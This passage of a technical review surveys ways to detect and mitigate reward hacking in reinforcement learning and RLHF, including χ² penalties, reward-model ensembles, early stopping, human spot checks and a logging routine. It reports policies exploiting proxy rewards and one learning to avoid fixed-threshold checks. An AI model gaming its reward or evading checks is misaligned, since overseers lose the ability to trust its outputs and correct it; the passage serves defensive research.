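Laidlaw and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the base policy. It covers the states the policy reaches as well as its actions, and it punishes rare behaviour more heavily. Suppose the policy always uses a trick that the base policy uses once in 100 episodes. The KL divergence is 4.6 and the χ² divergence is 99. For a trick used once in 10,000 episodes, they are 9.2 and 9,999. The researchers estimate the divergence with a discriminator, as in GAIL, and report higher true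 reward than with the usual penalty in their tests. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the weight of the penalty as

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where σ_proxy is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. A correlation of 0.5 requires twice the weight that 0.9 does. To estimate r, people would have to rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

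Ensembles have given mixed results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for them, but Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models. In Xu and Denil's tests, an ensemble failed when all its members were wrong in the same states, which is more likely when they start from the same pretrained model.

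Early stopping takes little effort if a team has a reliable signal for when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that provably avoids a fall in true reward. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector found signs of exploitation produced better responses than using a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

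Human checks can also be used to adjust the reward. Wang and colleagues simulated this by replacing the proxy score of some responses with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 points. Random checks were as effective, per check, as checks aimed at suspicious responses. When the checks followed a fixed threshold, slightly more responses than expected fell just below it, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid being checked.

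### A monitoring routine

Before training, a team should set aside some demonstrations and prompts, and choose a measure of success that plays no part in the reward. For the robot arm this could be a person counting lifts, and for a language model, people comparing its responses with those of the starting model. A second language model is cheaper, but it may share the reward's preferences. At regular intervals, the team then logs:

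1. the average learned reward and the independent score;
2. the AUC on the held-out demonstrations, calculated before the next refit;
3. response or episode length, and any other measurable feature, beside its average in the demonstrations;
4. the KL divergence from the starting policy;
5. about ten outputs chosen at random and the ten with the highest reward, for a person to inspect.

The clearest sign of exploitation is a learned reward that keeps rising while the independent score stays level or falls. This comparison works only for a frozen reward, because refitting changes the reward's scale between rounds. With a refitted reward, the team can also score the outputs with a saved early version, and rely more on the independent score and the features. A feature that moves past its average in the demonstrations and continues in the same direction is an early warning, especially if the AUC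 is below 0.5. A falling independent score is still a concern when the AUC is near 0.5 or the KL divergence is small.

Small samples can hide a real decline or suggest a false one. A win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 100 comparisons and 4 points with 400. A fall like the one in PARED's frozen run, from 79% to 58%, would show up with 100 comparisons, but a loss of 3 points would not.

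A reasonable rule is to pause training as soon as the inspected outputs show a clear exploit, and otherwise to stop when the independent score has not improved for two or three checks in a row. The team should then return to the checkpoint with the best independent score and correct the reward before continuing. Continuing from the exploiting policy is risky because, in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover even with a better reward. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice in those simulations. The final evaluation needs prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.
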